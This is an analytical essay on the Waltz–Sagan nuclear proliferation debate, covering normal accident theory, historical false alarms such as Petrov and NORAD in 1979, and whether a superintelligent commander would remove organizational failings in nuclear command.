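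RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* argues that matching the enemy's weapons does not guarantee the ability to strike second, because a single outdated atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground. According to the paper, awareness of this distinction, which seems obvious now, had grown only in the previous year or two. Waltz is confident that states will see what deterrence requires, but he takes for granted an idea that American strategists had needed years to work out.

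The Navy's leaders did not want Polaris, the missile that made submarines the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal. In the early 1950s senior officers feared that missiles would take money from traditional naval programs, and they insisted that the Strategic Air Command pay for any sea-based missiles. Submariners were unenthusiastic too, because they thought submarines existed to sink ships with torpedoes. Polaris's supporters had to go outside the Navy for an endorsement from the Killian Committee, a group of civilian advisers. Sagan thought it unclear whether or when a large missile submarine force would have existed without continued pressure from high-level civilians.

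The Air Force was similarly slow to develop intercontinental missiles. As late as 1956, LeMay ranked them sixth among its priorities, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile. The missiles got adequate funds only after the Killian Committee called for making them a national priority and civilian officials threatened to give the program to a separate agency. This is good evidence that the Air Force was devoted to bombers, but weaker evidence that this devotion made the force more vulnerable. The earliest intercontinental missiles had little protection and took time to fuel, so having them sooner would not necessarily have made the force harder to destroy.

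Soviet routines helped American intelligence find weapons that Moscow wanted to hide. In Cuba in 1962, construction crews laid out air-defense batteries in the same star-shaped pattern they used at home, which helped reveal the missiles. Analysts also learned to look for the triple fences that the Soviet military put around its secret missile silos and the wide curves it built into the access roads for long transporters.

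In the worst lapse, in the early 1970s, the Soviet navy sent many unencrypted messages to its Pacific missile-submarine base through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk, and it put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. The crew of the USS *Halibut* found the cable and tapped it. The intercepted patrol orders allowed the US Navy to keep an attack submarine behind each Soviet missile submarine in the Pacific. The Soviet General Staff went on using the cable until an American spy told Moscow about the operation.

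These cases weaken the earlier calculation's assumption that each warhead's chance of surviving a disarming strike is independent of the others'. Under that assumption, ten warheads with a 10% chance each left at least one survivor about 65% of the time. But if the warheads share a routine, and an attacker has a 90% chance of discovering one habit that exposes all ten, the chance that any survive drops to 10%. The attacker will also probably know whether it has discovered the habit. A government that attacks only after discovering it faces a chance of retaliation close to zero, which eliminates Waltz's wide margin.

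Something like this happened to a conventional force in June 1967. Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, and President Nasser said publicly that fear of his bombers deterred Israel from war. But the Egyptian air force parked most of its planes wing-tip to wing-tip, and its dawn patrols and alerts routinely ended at 7:30. The Israelis attacked at 7:45, while the Egyptian pilots were at breakfast, and destroyed most of the force within hours.

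### Replies from Waltz, Seng and a historian

Waltz's main answer was that states facing nuclear destruction have "every incentive" to look after their weapons. Sagan did not dispute this, but he examined whether that incentive influenced the people who wrote basing regulations and encrypted messages. In several of his cases, it clearly had not.

Waltz's stronger reply was that deterrence can tolerate a good deal of incompetence. In the revised edition of their book, he pointed out that someone could drive a bomb across a border in a truck, and he blamed "decades of fuzzy thinking" for the superpowers' belief that they needed far more than a small hidden force. Sagan replied that if fuzzy thinking can make a state build too many weapons, it can also make a state protect them too little. That is a fair point, but building too many is the less dangerous mistake, because the state has more weapons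 left when some prove vulnerable.

Most of Sagan's cases also involve only part of an arsenal. For example, the submarines that the US Navy followed in the Pacific were one part of a very large Soviet force. China is the important exception. It tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure second-strike force until the early 1980s, according to Sagan, partly because the officers in charge of its missiles asked for more of them and did not pursue ways to protect the ones they had. Good camouflage and cave basing came only after Mao approved a weapons institute's proposal in 1975. The organizational failure lasted well over a decade, yet nobody attacked. Waltz could reasonably say that Chinese weapons deterred attack even while they were vulnerable, though the American alert in 1969 makes it hard to know how much they contributed.

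In his 1997 article "Less is More", Jordan Seng argued that the size of an arsenal affects how hard it is to control. Sagan had studied enormous organizations, but a state with a handful of weapons can hide them and needs only a few trusted people and simple procedures to look after them. Arithmetic supports Seng's argument, since ten units can interact in 45 pairs and a thousand in 499,500. A small force therefore has far fewer relationships to manage and less need for the rigid routines that Sagan feared.

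Karl (2001), in *Lessons for Proliferation Scholarship in South Asia*, found early support for this kind of optimism after the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998. By all accounts neither country had deployed nuclear-armed forces. Both seemed to store their weapons as components, and India would probably have needed several days to a week to deploy a few. Neither had an advanced warning system whose false alarm could trigger a launch. Karl judged, provisionally, that the record so far favored the optimists. Narang's later assessment that Pakistan would probably hand usable weapons to field units early in a war weakens part of that judgment.

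Sagan agreed with Seng in part. He ended his chapter by urging the United States and Russia to become more like some new nuclear states by keeping very small arsenals, storing warheads apart from missiles and putting civilian organizations in charge of them. But he did not think that small or secretive states avoid organizational routines. In the early 1990s North Korea tried to hide nuclear waste at its Yongbyon reactor in storage sites that closely copied a Soviet design, and American analysts recognized the distinctive pattern of round and square holes. If a state has few weapons or sites to hide, one such habit could expose them all. Feaver (1997) disagreed with Seng in *Neooptimists and the enduring problem of nuclear proliferation*, published in the same issue of *Security Studies*. Feaver's always/never dilemma applies to small arsenals too, because an enemy can kill or cut off the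 few trusted people who guard them.

In the National Interest review discussed earlier, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found most of Sagan's points hard to dispute but thought his overall position odd. If the danger lies in how militaries manage nuclear weapons, good management would remove it, and a world of many nuclear states would be as stable as Waltz claimed. Trachtenberg thought Sagan had therefore conceded the core of Waltz's argument. Sagan's focus on management also leaves out wars that begin because two well-run governments each expect the other to back down.

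Trachtenberg's evidence also weakens the contrast between eager officers and careful civilians. He quotes Eisenhower saying in private that once a nuclear exchange had begun, the United States "could not stop" until it had "finished off the enemy". Kennedy too assumed that a war in Europe would leave America no choice but to use nuclear weapons. Both presidents were talking about a war already under way, so these statements don't contradict Eisenhower's refusal to start one. But they suggest that civilian control restrained the decision to start a war much more than it would have restrained how the country fought one.

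Sagan's documents have a further weakness as evidence. Staff officers have a duty to prepare options, and an officer who knows that the president will decide can recommend drastic action without bearing responsibility for it. Twining's memorandum shows what he was willing to urge on the other chiefs, but it is less certain that he would have given the order himself.

### When civilians overruled the officers

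American civilians refused the preventive war that officers proposed and pushed the services toward forces that could survive an attack. Waltz's supporters can say that the state as a whole behaved as he predicted, even if some of its generals wanted otherwise. They can add that the military was not uniformly an obstacle, since the Air Force funded RAND and its senior leaders accepted the new plan for the bombers.

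Sagan picked the United States as a hard test for his theory. He argued that the narrow military case for preventive war might have prevailed there without the broader objections of Truman and Eisenhower, though he did not claim that the country had come close to launching such a war. He also argued that some other nuclear states would have nobody in a position to raise those objections. The presidents' vetoes therefore support his claims about officers better than they support his forecast about states. Testing the forecast would require evidence of how nuclear states behave when officers govern.

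Pakistan comes closest to the case Sagan fears, a military-controlled government that starts a preventive war, though his examples predate its nuclear weapons. In 1962 senior officers urged President Ayub Khan, who led a military-controlled government, to attack India while its army was fighting China, and he refused. In 1965 his government did choose preventive war, hoping to take Kashmir before India completed an expected military build-up. This history makes Sagan's fear reasonable, but it doesn't show whether an Indian bomb would have stopped Ayub in 1965.

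A policymaker might side with Sagan even while thinking Waltz is right more often. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. Knopf argues more carefully that social scientists prefer the theory whose predictions succeed more often, but that such a theory may still be a bad guide to policy if its few failures are nuclear wars. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that Sagan described military organizations correctly.

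Sagan's remedy was civilian control with checks and balances. It worked in his American cases because people outside the service involved had different responsibilities and enough power to insist on their views. RAND's analysts had no bomber command to protect, and Eisenhower would have been responsible for the aftermath of a war as well as the fighting. If one superintelligence did the planning, advising and deciding, there would be no such outsider unless someone deliberately kept one.

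Sagan had little hope that the remedy would spread, even among human governments. Powerful militaries rarely want to give up their influence. Unpopular civilian rulers may fear a coup more than a foreign attack, and so may promote officers for loyalty and avoid building a competent professional force. He concluded that efforts to improve relations between civilians and soldiers would probably be most effective "precisely where they are least needed".

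## The dispute over accidents and near misses

A civilian veto can stop a plan for preventive war, but it can't prevent accidents, because nobody proposes them. Sagan's third requirement was that no weapon go off by mistake or without authority, and Waltz thought states would meet it almost as a matter of course. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he observed that every nuclear country starts with crude forces and that all of them had so far kept control. Relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China were at their worst when their weapons were crudest, so he asked why newer nuclear states should find control harder. He reasoned that they would not want to suffer retaliation for an accidental strike.

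In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Schelling (1960) argued that an accident leads to war only if somebody decides to act on it. A false alarm is dangerous only if somebody thinks it is dangerous to wait. Forces that can survive an attack reduce the pressure to strike first, so they also give leaders time to check an alarm. Schelling distinguished a force prone to accidents from one prone to accidental war. Bombers that patrol with their weapons aboard may crash more often than bombers on the ground, but a country with bombers in the air need not react at once to an ambiguous signal.

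On this view, the yearly risk of accidental war is roughly *a* × *q*, where *a* is the number of serious accidents and false alarms in a year and *q* is the chance that any one of them leads to war. Waltz and Schelling relied on *q* being small. Sagan thought *a* was much larger than people knew, and that *q* depended partly on luck.

### Two theories of hazardous technology

Perrow, whom Sagan quoted on conflict in organizations, published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system will eventually have a serious accident if it has two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning its parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't readily understand. The other is tight coupling, meaning events follow each other quickly in a fixed order, with little slack. Slack gives people time to work out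 what has gone wrong in a complex system, and a simple system fails in ways they can foresee, even if it is tightly coupled. A system with both properties can fail faster than anyone can understand it. Perrow called such accidents normal because they are to be expected, even if they are rare.

Nuclear forces seem to fit this description. They are complex because they connect many sensors, computers and commands. They are tightly coupled by design because the weapons have to be usable within minutes of an attack. A commander that acted at machine speed could leave even less time to correct errors.

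Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organizations that seemed to contradict Perrow's prediction, including aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and the electrical grid. Their work became high reliability theory, which holds that well-designed and well-led organizations can run hazardous technology with almost no serious accidents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarizes the habits researchers found in these organizations. They study near misses closely and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They include different kinds of experts so that no single interpretation goes unchallenged, and they practice improvising. A small group always monitors whether the system is behaving as expected given its inputs, and anyone can halt operations.

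Sagan set the theories against each other in a comparison that Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, reproduces. In substance it runs as follows:

| Issue | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Good design and management can prevent accidents | Accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems |
| Safety as a goal | It comes first | It competes with other goals |
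| Redundancy | Backups make a reliable whole from unreliable parts | Backups add complexity, hide faults and encourage risk-taking |
| Who decides | People on the spot | Complexity calls for local decisions and tight coupling for central ones |
| Culture and training | They prepare operators to respond well | Nobody can train for what nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Organizations learn from trial and error | Blame, bad reporting and rewritten history prevent learning |

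### Sagan's test on American nuclear forces

The United States has kept thousands of nuclear weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. Taken alone, that outcome supports high reliability theory. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified records to investigate how it had happened. If high reliability theory was right, he should have found that safety came first, that backups helped and that commands learned from their mistakes. Borrie reports that Sagan instead found every characteristic listed under normal accident theory.

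Sagan also added politics to Perrow's account. Senior officers have reason to blame an operator when something goes wrong, because this clears them of responsibility and firing a person usually costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about mistakes. Budget priorities can also work against safety. In the 1970s, according to Borrie, the Air Force resisted proposals from scientists at Sandia National Laboratories for extra safety devices in warheads, because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons.

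The Cuban missile crisis supplied much of Sagan's evidence. Early in the crisis, the Strategic Air Command secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth in a previously scheduled test. Nobody responsible seems to have considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the nine warheads and misread the launch. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them immediately on their own. Investigators looked into this after the crisis, but someone altered the evidence to hide it from higher authorities. The commands left the relevant procedures unchanged and repeated similar risky operations during the nuclear alert of October 1973.

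The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes a closing passage in which Sagan wrote that the military had done its task "with less success than we knew" but with more than we should have expected. He blamed the limits of organizations in general, not incompetence. His theory is hard to refute because it predicts that serious accidents will happen but not when, so no finite run of safe years contradicts it.

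### When a safeguard causes the accident

Sagan's best example in the disagreement about backups comes from Thule, Greenland, where the United States had built a radar to warn of Soviet missiles. If the radar link went dead, commanders would not know whether the equipment had failed or the Soviets had destroyed it. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, therefore installed sensors at the base to detect a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command wanted its own source of information, so it kept a B-52 from the airborne alert force circling overhead, armed with thermonuclear bombs. No one at headquarters had imagined that the bomber might crash and set off a nuclear explosion, which would have looked exactly like the attack the bomber was there to confirm. A B-52 did crash near Thule in January 1968, without a nuclear explosion. Civilian officials then ended the airborne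 alert, but the Strategic Air Command still planned to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

Backups can add less safety than expected, even when they cause no accidents themselves, because of common-cause failure, in which a shared flaw makes several components fail together. Suppose that a detector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a given day. If two detectors err independently, both will raise false alarms on one day in a million. But if 1% of each detector's false alarms come from a shared flaw, such as the same faulty software, both will do so on about 11 days in a million. Adding a third detector with the same flaw reduces the chance that all three raise false alarms only to about 10 in a million, although an engineer who assumed independence would expect one in a billion. Identical copies of one AI would presumably share far more than 1% of their errors.

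Sagan extended the argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which warned against the rush to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. He argued that extra guards can make security worse in three ways. A shared weakness may defeat all of them, each may relax because the others are watching, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses.

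Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's arguments prove only that managers need to think carefully about the number of guards, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. This seems right, and it applies to nuclear weapons too. In 1961 a B-52 dropped two four-megaton bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of them began its detonation process. Borrie recounts that every safety system failed except a single low-voltage switch. Those failures are alarming, but the accident also shows why it helps to have more than one safeguard.

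### Five incidents

**The false radar warning, 28 October 1962.** Radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to strike Tampa, Florida. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* explains that a simulation tape was running when a satellite appeared on the instruments. Either event alone would probably have fooled no one, which makes the incident an example of a complex interaction. No safeguard exposed the error in time, and according to Sagan, officers discovered it only after no explosion occurred in Tampa. It helped that a single missile aimed at a city did not threaten the American retaliatory force, so nobody had to fire before it landed.

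On 27 October 1962, the American pilot Charles Maultsby accidentally flew a U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union. The Daily Beast's *How the Aurora Borealis Almost Started World War III* attributes his navigation error to the northern lights. Soviet fighters took off from two bases with orders to shoot him down, and the US Air Force sent two F-102 interceptors to protect him. ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war* adds that crews had replaced the interceptors' conventional missiles with nuclear ones because of a heightened alert earlier that week. The alert was a response to the Cuban missile crisis, and no one had planned for those weapons to go on a rescue mission near Soviet airspace.

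American listening posts could track both Maultsby and the fighters chasing him by intercepting Soviet air-defense traffic. The National Security Archive's *The Soviet Plan to Destroy Guantanamo* (2008) reports that the eavesdropping was so secret that no one could tell him what it revealed. Navigators instead told him to turn left until he saw Orion's Belt off his right wingtip, which would point him toward Alaska. He ran out of fuel as he left Soviet airspace and glided to a landing. High reliability theorists admire this kind of improvisation, but it was mostly luck that the Soviet fighters didn't reach him first.

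On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. Engineers never managed to reproduce the fault. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the familiar version, in which a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, a distortion. Screens at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed the same attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, reportedly heard that 2,200 missiles were coming and was a minute away from calling President Carter when he learned that other sensors had detected nothing. The account of Brzezinski's near-call rests on a memoir by Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski.

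Officers used independent sensors to identify the 1979 NORAD warning as false. They noticed contradictions within sixty seconds, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to Carter, which Brzezinski's military assistant forwarded with the memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars that should have seen them were working normally and detected none. Officers judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes.

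**The Soviet satellite alarm, 26 September 1983.** Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. Shortly after midnight the system reported one American launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*) think that high clouds over Montana reflected sunlight straight into a satellite's sensors. The designers had chosen a low viewing angle to prevent false alarms, because the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the equinox, however, that angle lined the satellite up with the sun and the missile fields, which made the reflection possible.

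Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm because he reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and he had no confirmation from ground radar. The Chatham House case study adds that the computer had given its warning the highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious, since he didn't believe a warning could be that reliable in those conditions. He later put the odds that the alert was real at 50/50. He was on duty only because a colleague was sick, and he had spent weeks debugging the main computer. In his view, investigators then tried to make him a scapegoat for hardware that the authorities had rushed into service. But the Soviet Union did learn from the incident, and the next year it apparently added a satellite that viewed the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that glare could not cause false readings from both.

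It is less clear that Petrov alone prevented a war, because his superiors, the General Staff and the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov would all have had to act on the warning. Chatham House believes that Soviet policy was to launch under attack, not merely on warning. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* notes that people still debate how close each of these incidents came to war.

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew into Pakistan and crashed near the city of Mian Channu. India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Two years later, the air force told a court that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box (Editorji, *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*, 2024). Nothing stopped the missile after launch. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile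 Into Pakistan*, points out that a crisis was avoided because the missile carried no nuclear warhead, hit no military target and killed no civilians, and because relations were fairly calm. Pakistan did not fire back, even though India took 48 hours to officially confirm the mistake.

The inquiry blamed deviation from standard procedures, and the government dismissed three officers, according to Janes (2022). One of them went to court and accused the air force of concealing material facts, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). His account is self-interested, but Sagan would have predicted that the inquiry would blame operators. The damage to trust may matter more. Kazmi, in a study for a Pakistani research center, rules out an accident and thinks India most likely targeted Pakistan deliberately. A government that reasoned this way in a crisis would have a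 much higher q than Pakistan had in March 2022.

### Luck, or safeguards that worked

Sagan calls the difficulty of interpreting such events "the catch 22 of close calls", as the Hudson Institute notes. An alarm that ends harmlessly shows both that the system can fail and that something caught the failure. Brown took the hopeful view in 1979, telling Carter that the alarm had been a freak incident, that people at every level had used good judgment, and that the system corrected errors before they could spread. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green make a similar point about the whole record in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), finding no known case of accidental war and noting that nuclear states have spent vast resources on preventing unintended escalation.

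The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* argues that past systems achieved a high level of safety through rigorous engineering, and that this rigor should be preserved. It concludes that such rigor would rule out AI, because no one can give adequate assurances about how AI will behave.

Later events were awkward for Brown's side. He had assured Carter that a new rule about connecting test computers had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. Seven months later, NORAD's computers produced more false alarms for a different reason. A faulty 46-cent chip put the digit 2 in place of zeros in routine messages, which then reported 2 and later 200 incoming missiles. Brown now warned Carter that another, unrelated malfunction might someday cause false alarms. This is close to Perrow's view that people can fix each known fault and still be surprised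 by the next. But NORAD sent up no fighters this time, so it had learned something from the November incident.

Petrov's rule that a real attack would be massive gave the right answer in 1983, but it would have given the wrong one in 1979, when the false alarm showed more than 2,000 missiles. Comparing the alarm with independent sensors would have worked both times, which is a reason to rely on well-designed safeguards rather than one officer's intuition, however good.

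But the timing of an alarm matters, and no safeguard controls that. Suppose that a warning system never misses a real attack but produces one convincing false alarm a year, on a random day. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000 during a calm period, an alarm has only about a 0.4% chance of being real. If that daily chance rises to 1 in 100 in a severe crisis, the same alarm is almost 80% likely to be real, and an officer who reasons perfectly will believe it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that low tension in 1979 encouraged skepticism from the start. Schelling's remedy still helps, since a country with survivable forces can wait even when it thinks an attack is probable.

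Sagan expected newer nuclear states to have less time to wait before responding to an apparent attack. Many border their rivals, which shortens their warning time, and some may pre-delegate authority to fire. During the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein gave officers authority over 25 missiles with biological warheads and 50 chemical warheads, to be fired at Israel if the officers believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. On January 28, American bombs set off an ammunition bunker near Basra, causing an explosion so large that both the Soviets and the Israelis contacted Washington about it. The Iraqi officers did not mistake it for a nuclear attack. Waltz had asked why new nuclear states should have more trouble than old ones. The Iraqi case is a fairly good answer, although the weapons were not nuclear and nobody fired them.

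### How much 77 safe years can prove

There was also no accidental nuclear war in the 77 years used to test Waltz's claim about deliberate war. If each year carried the same independent risk r, the chance of 77 years without an accidental war would be (1 − r)^77. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3.8%, so we can reject any higher constant risk with 95% confidence.

Below that level, the record again does little to distinguish one risk from another. The chance of such a record is 46% at a yearly risk of 1% and about 93% at 0.1%, so someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should now favor the lower one by only two to one. We would need about 298 safe years to reject a 1% risk at the same level of confidence. Yet the difference matters, because over a century a 1% yearly risk adds up to a 63% chance of war and a 0.1% risk to less than 10%.

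Even these modest conclusions assume a constant risk. Waltz would presumably say that the risk fell as states gained experience, and Sagan that it rises sharply in crises, which would make a few weeks in 1962 more informative than many quiet years. The record also suffers from a selection effect, since a full-scale war would have left fewer people to examine it. Borrie compares people who rely on the record to a turkey whose confidence grows with each feeding until the day before Thanksgiving. He adds that Europeans in 1914 could look back on a century without a war as destructive as the Napoleonic ones.

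Counting near misses hardly changes the upper bound on the yearly rate of nuclear use. Borrie reprints a list of 13 incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. If each had had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear use, there would still have been a 51% chance that none did. By the rule of thumb used earlier for wars between nuclear states, 13 harmless outcomes allow q, the chance that an incident ends in nuclear use, to be as high as about 3/13. Multiplying that by a, the rate of 13 incidents in 77 years, gives 3/77 a year, almost exactly the earlier bound. Finding a thousand more forgotten alarms would not change this result, because it would raise a and lower the largest plausible q by the same factor.

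So a count of near misses can't settle the dispute. Their details can help, because they show how many independent barriers were left each time. At Goldsboro only one switch was left, whereas in 1979 several working sensors contradicted the display within a minute. Governments keep most such details secret, which is one reason Borrie endorses Sagan's view that those who expect indefinite safety should have to prove it. Borrie also observes that most people would refuse to board an airliner with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing, which is the same as the lower of the two annual risks above (0.1%).

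## Which organizational failings a superintelligent commander would remove

Sagan blamed the failings of nuclear organizations on several causes, and greater intelligence would not affect all of them equally. Suppose a state puts a superintelligence in command of its arsenal, and the system has exactly the goals the state intends: to keep the country and its deterrent safe, avoid needless wars and prevent accidents. We can then ask whether it would pursue those goals better than a military organization does.

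The table sorts Sagan's mechanisms by their main cause. Both the sorting and the predictions are inferences from what he wrote about human organizations, since nobody has observed a superintelligent commander.

| Main cause | Mechanism | Under superintelligent command |
|---|---|---|
| Careers and training | Officers' bias toward attack | Mostly goes |
| Careers and training | Rivalry between services | Goes from command, stays in procurement |
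| Careers and training | Hiding mistakes to avoid blame | Mostly goes |
| Attention and calculation | Routines an enemy can learn | Shrinks |
| Attention and calculation | Satisficing and narrow search | Shrinks, but less against an equally able rival |
| Attention and calculation | Learning only after a failure | Shrinks as far as simulations are accurate |
| Structure of the technology | Interactions nobody planned | Could shrink or grow |
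| Structure of the technology | Tight coupling | Stays, and may grow between rivals |

The failings that come from careers look easiest to remove. The officers Sagan describes expected war partly because of who joins the military and what the profession teaches. A superintelligence might well have learned from the same Air Force manuals that supported preventive war, but it would also know Eisenhower's objections, and nobody would promote it for agreeing with the manuals. Because we assume it shares all of the state's goals, it would take into account the ruined land that a victory would leave, as Eisenhower did. It would also have no reputation to protect by hiding errors.

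A superintelligent commander would only partly remove the effects of service rivalry, because it could use only the weapons already bought. A superintelligence running American forces in 1956 would have had LeMay's bombers but no Polaris submarines, however clearly it saw the need for them.

A superintelligence could replan each day much of what organizations leave to routine. In 1967 it might have randomized the Egyptian air force's patrol times each morning, so that Israeli planners could not count on a gap at 7:45. But some routines help keep the peace. A rival that has seen the same exercise every autumn can recognize it as an exercise, while constantly changing nuclear operations may look like preparations for an attack. A commander that understood this would keep some routines.

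### The optimist's case

Horowitz points out that tired, angry or badly trained people make deadly mistakes in war. A machine does not tire, and it gains nothing by telling a superior what he wants to hear. Horowitz and colleagues add that automation has already improved safety in nuclear power plants and commercial airliners.

Putting all the evidence in one place might help even more. In several of the false alarms and accidents described earlier, somebody had the fact that would have cleared up the confusion, but the person who needed it did not. American listening posts could track Maultsby's U-2 over the Soviet Union, but secrecy kept them from telling him where he was. In 1979, NORAD's computers were running a simulated attack while its officers tried to work out why missiles had appeared on their screens. A single commander with access to every sensor, log and schedule would have had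 both facts.

Recent results in mathematics make it more believable that a machine could find what generations of specialists have missed. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems. *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, compared theoretical computer science's progress in those 24 hours favorably with that of the previous three decades. According to the same post, however, the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Mathematics is also a favorable case because people or programs can check a proof, whereas nobody can check a forecast of how a nuclear crisis would have ended.

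Sagan thought that organizations learn mainly from failure, which is too dangerous when a failure could mean nuclear war. A superintelligence could simulate attacks on its own forces and correct the weaknesses it found. Horowitz suggests that recognizing a launch faster could also give leaders more time to decide. Officers needed almost six minutes to judge the 1979 warning false. A machine that reached the same conclusion in seconds would free most of that time, provided the state did not launch sooner instead.

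### The bomber bases again

Suppose a superintelligence had planned for the Strategic Air Command in the mid-1950s, when the command intended to send its bombers to crowded overseas bases within Soviet reach. It would first have changed the measure of success from money saved on pipelines and roads to the number of bombers still able to retaliate after an attack.

As an invented example, suppose 200 bombers are split evenly among 10 bases, and one bomb destroys everything on the base it hits. The enemy sends 20 aircraft with one bomb each, two to every base, and each has a 70% chance of getting through. A base survives only if both fail, which happens 9% of the time, so on average 18 bombers survive. If the same bombers were spread evenly over 40 bases, the 20 aircraft could attack only half of the bases and would destroy 14 on average, leaving 130 bombers. The commander could compare this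 plan with others, such as keeping the bombers in America and refueling them in flight, and look for the new weakness in each, such as dependence on tanker aircraft.

RAND's analysts recognized the real problem in the 1950s without superintelligence, but they struggled to get the command to listen. A superintelligent adviser might have met the same resistance, since officers who feared embarrassment before Congress would have feared it whether the criticism came from a person or a machine. A superintelligence with the authority to decide could have changed the plan itself. Most of the improvement in this case would therefore come from removing the command's private interests from the decision, and only a little from greater intelligence.

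A superintelligent commander could also have misjudged whether the bombers were safe. The command's habits dated from the Second World War, when enemy raids destroyed some American bombers on the ground but could not wipe out most of the force at once. A simulation based on the same assumption about Soviet raids would have shown the force to be safe however many times it was run. A superintelligence would probably have questioned the assumption, but it would have needed information about Soviet aircraft to replace it with a better one, and a simulation cannot supply that information.

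### Why any commander has to take shortcuts

Bounded rationality, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed for people and firms, also applies to any physical machine. Russell and Subramanian (*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, 1995) define a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximize its expected utility, given what it has observed. They conclude that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action requires computation, which takes time. For example, a chess program might be certain to find the right move eventually but take 10^50 times too long.

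Bounded optimality is a standard that a real machine can meet. Of all the programs a given machine can run, the bounded-optimal one has the highest expected value in the environment the machine will face. The standard selects the best program overall, so that program may not take the best action on every occasion. A bounded-optimal commander would still use rules of thumb and stop searching when time ran out. It would do these things much better than a general staff, but it could do badly in a rare situation, such as a nuclear crisis, if handling that situation well would make it worse at common ones.

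Even a very powerful commander could lack the computing power to predict a rival who is trying to predict it. Game theory's usual answer is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and moves has at least one, if the players may choose at random. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, showed that finding one is "PPAD-complete", meaning it is as hard as any problem in a large class for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Solving such a problem is like following a trail that certainly ends but may be astronomically long. They drew a lesson for economics: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." Their proof covered games with three players, and Chen and Deng soon extended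 the result to two.

Efficient methods exist for solving two-player games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, but nuclear rivalry is not such a game, because both sides would lose from a war. Having the players move one at a time with everything in view does not, in general, make a game easier to solve. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2025) shows that finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete too in two-player games of this kind, where play moves from one situation to another over time. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves that in one broad family of games, even an approximate correlated equilibrium, in which the players can coordinate on a shared signal, is as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists had thought correlated equilibria were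 easier to compute.

These results describe the worst case, and many particular games are easy to solve. Waltz's version of deterrence doesn't require finding an equilibrium, since a commander only has to see that losing cities would be far worse than giving up the prize. The difficulty matters more during a crisis, when both sides have many moves left and each move changes what the other side will believe.

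A search for hidden faults has a similar problem. The Modern War Institute at West Point cites an estimate that American nuclear command and control contains more than 250 separate systems. If each of 250 systems can work or fail, there are 2^250 combinations, or about 2 × 10^75. No machine could examine them one at a time, so the commander would have to find the dangerous ones by reasoning about how the systems connect. That often works, but no known method is fast on every problem of this kind. Whether such a method exists is essentially the P versus NP question in computer science.

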